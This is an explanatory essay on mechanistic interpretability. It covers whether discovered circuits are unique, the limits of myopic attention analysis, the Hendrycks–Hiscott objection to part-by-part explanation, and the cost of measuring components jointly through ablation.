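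A commenter on the post suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table and the original network should give different answers. Another commenter had tried the fix that the post calls most promising, a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to, and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers of a Qwen 3 model.

This bias affects the Dallas graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku unevenly. The "Texas" step is fairly secure, because it appeared despite a training objective that favours skipping such steps, and swapping it changed the answer in the original model. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is less secure, because it may be either a real shortcut or a longer route that the transcoder compressed.

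### Is a discovered circuit the only one?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested whether exactly one explanation meets the usual standards. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Several parts of the network each reproduced the whole network's output perfectly. For a given part, several assignments of logic gates to its neurons fitted equally well. The researchers also started with a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons that respond to swaps as the algorithm's variables would. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, each in more than one place.

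Two algorithms can give the same answers through different intermediate steps. To compute XOR, one algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accepts either case. Their outputs always match, so evidence that one of them fits doesn't rule out the other.

Such ambiguity is different from redundancy. If two circuits each reproduce an answer, they may be two inputs to an OR gate, where either is enough, or they may share the parts that matter. Removing one circuit and then both from the full model would help distinguish these cases.

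Makou and colleagues attribute the variety among their 75 copying circuits mainly to the search. When several connections are individually dispensable, a greedy search keeps some and drops others, and small differences in the input can change which. They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides this variety by keeping all outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search rejected. This makes the selected connections look more accurate than they are. To find the stable part of a circuit, they recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

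Training the same design again from different random weights changes the attention heads, most of all in the middle layers. The residual stream varies less between runs. A circuit listed head by head therefore describes one trained model, even if other models use the same general steps.

Methods that look at one part without intervening face a stricter limit. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict brackets in strings such as "[()]". They proved that a two-layer transformer can predict perfectly with very different attention patterns, even one that attends equally to every position. A head therefore need not attend to the last bracket that is still open, although the obvious algorithm keeps track of it.

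The proof relies on the fact that a completed pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so the same tokens can follow "[()" and "[". The attention on an opening bracket and its partner only has to stay in a fixed ratio, so that what the head copies from the two can cancel. Many attention patterns meet this condition. In experiments, trained models with at least 97 percent accuracy usually didn't show the expected pattern.

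Another theorem by Wen and colleagues shows that pruning a larger random transformer can approximate any given transformer. Inspecting single weight matrices therefore can't reliably reveal what the whole network computes. This undermines conclusions based on one attention pattern alone, but Wen and colleagues say it doesn't contradict research on circuits, which examines how the parts of a particular model work together.

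### The objection to explaining a model part by part

In an AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. They were responding partly to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for more interpretability research a month earlier. They compare a language model to the weather or the brain, where huge numbers of weak nonlinear connections produce behaviour that nobody can predict by tracing each part.

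They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out exceptions, which are often where risks come from. Such an explanation takes about a paragraph, while the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. As one example of a poor track record, they cite DeepMind researchers who spent months finding the components that Chinchilla 70B uses for a task. The resulting explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

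Finally, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing whole layers. They think this means that how the components are organised matters more than any component alone. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and using those patterns to steer models directly.

The argument from layers is the weakest of these. Removing a layer may do little harm simply because the layer made a small change, which doesn't mean that explaining the parts is hopeless.

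The comparison with the weather also combines two properties that can occur separately, many parts and large interactions between them. If a computation has many parts that interact little, measuring them one at a time works. Part-by-part explanation fails when the interactions are large. Researchers can measure the size of these interactions, and in the name circuit they are large for some heads and close to zero for others.

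The argument about exceptions is stronger. In the one-layer model that Turner, Wu and Batson studied, capturing 99 percent of the benefit takes more than five times as many links as capturing 90 percent, so most of a nearly complete explanation would cover the last tenth of the benefit. Researchers can still use a partial explanation to predict particular failures, as they did with the name circuit for sentences that repeat the correct name.

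Representation engineering changes a pattern across many neurons at once, so it can succeed where removing one component at a time fails. But it doesn't avoid the problem of interactions, because it doesn't show which paths produced the pattern or whether a backup would restore it. A direction that changes the output also isn't necessarily one the model normally uses. The method may still be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model.

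Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should provide. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop looking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the model's behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field should work with philosophers to clarify concepts such as explanation.

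### What measuring jointly repairs, and what it costs

The price depends on how many combinations a researcher tests. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and one pair of prompts, the number of runs is:

| Experiment | Runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head | 146 | Single costs |
| Remove and restore each head | 290 | Each head's interaction with the rest of the model |
| Remove each head and each pair | 10,442 | Which pairs interact |
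| Remove every possible set | 2.2 × 10^43 | All interactions |

The counts include one run on each unchanged prompt. The second experiment takes only about twice as much compute as the first and shows where single removals mislead, so there is little reason to leave it out. Testing all pairs of components is feasible in a small model, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, and there are far too many pairs of single neurons to test. Testing pairs also misses an OR gate with three members.

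Researchers can skip most of the runs if they know roughly where to look. Conditional co-ablation removes one chosen group and then retests every other head, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of heads. Sorting the 26 heads of the name circuit into their seven classes reduces the 67 million combinations to 128.

Measuring components together can also reveal an overlap between ones that look independent. In the models with two core neurons for the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues weakened each neuron separately and then both together. At low doses, weakening both changed the later components more than the two separate effects combined. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to signal that one neuron still carries when only the other is weakened.

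Removing more features can't correct for flaws in the features themselves. If a transcoder has merged two steps into one feature, removing its features in every combination won't separate those steps. More removals also can't guarantee that a circuit reflects the model's computation. Drori showed with a nonsense task that a search can find a circuit for a rule the model had no reason to learn.

Grouping components also requires knowledge of their roles that researchers often lack. Seven classes are enough for the name circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do. If a group contains heads with different roles, the measured interaction combines their effects, and those of a chain and a backup in the same group can cancel to zero.
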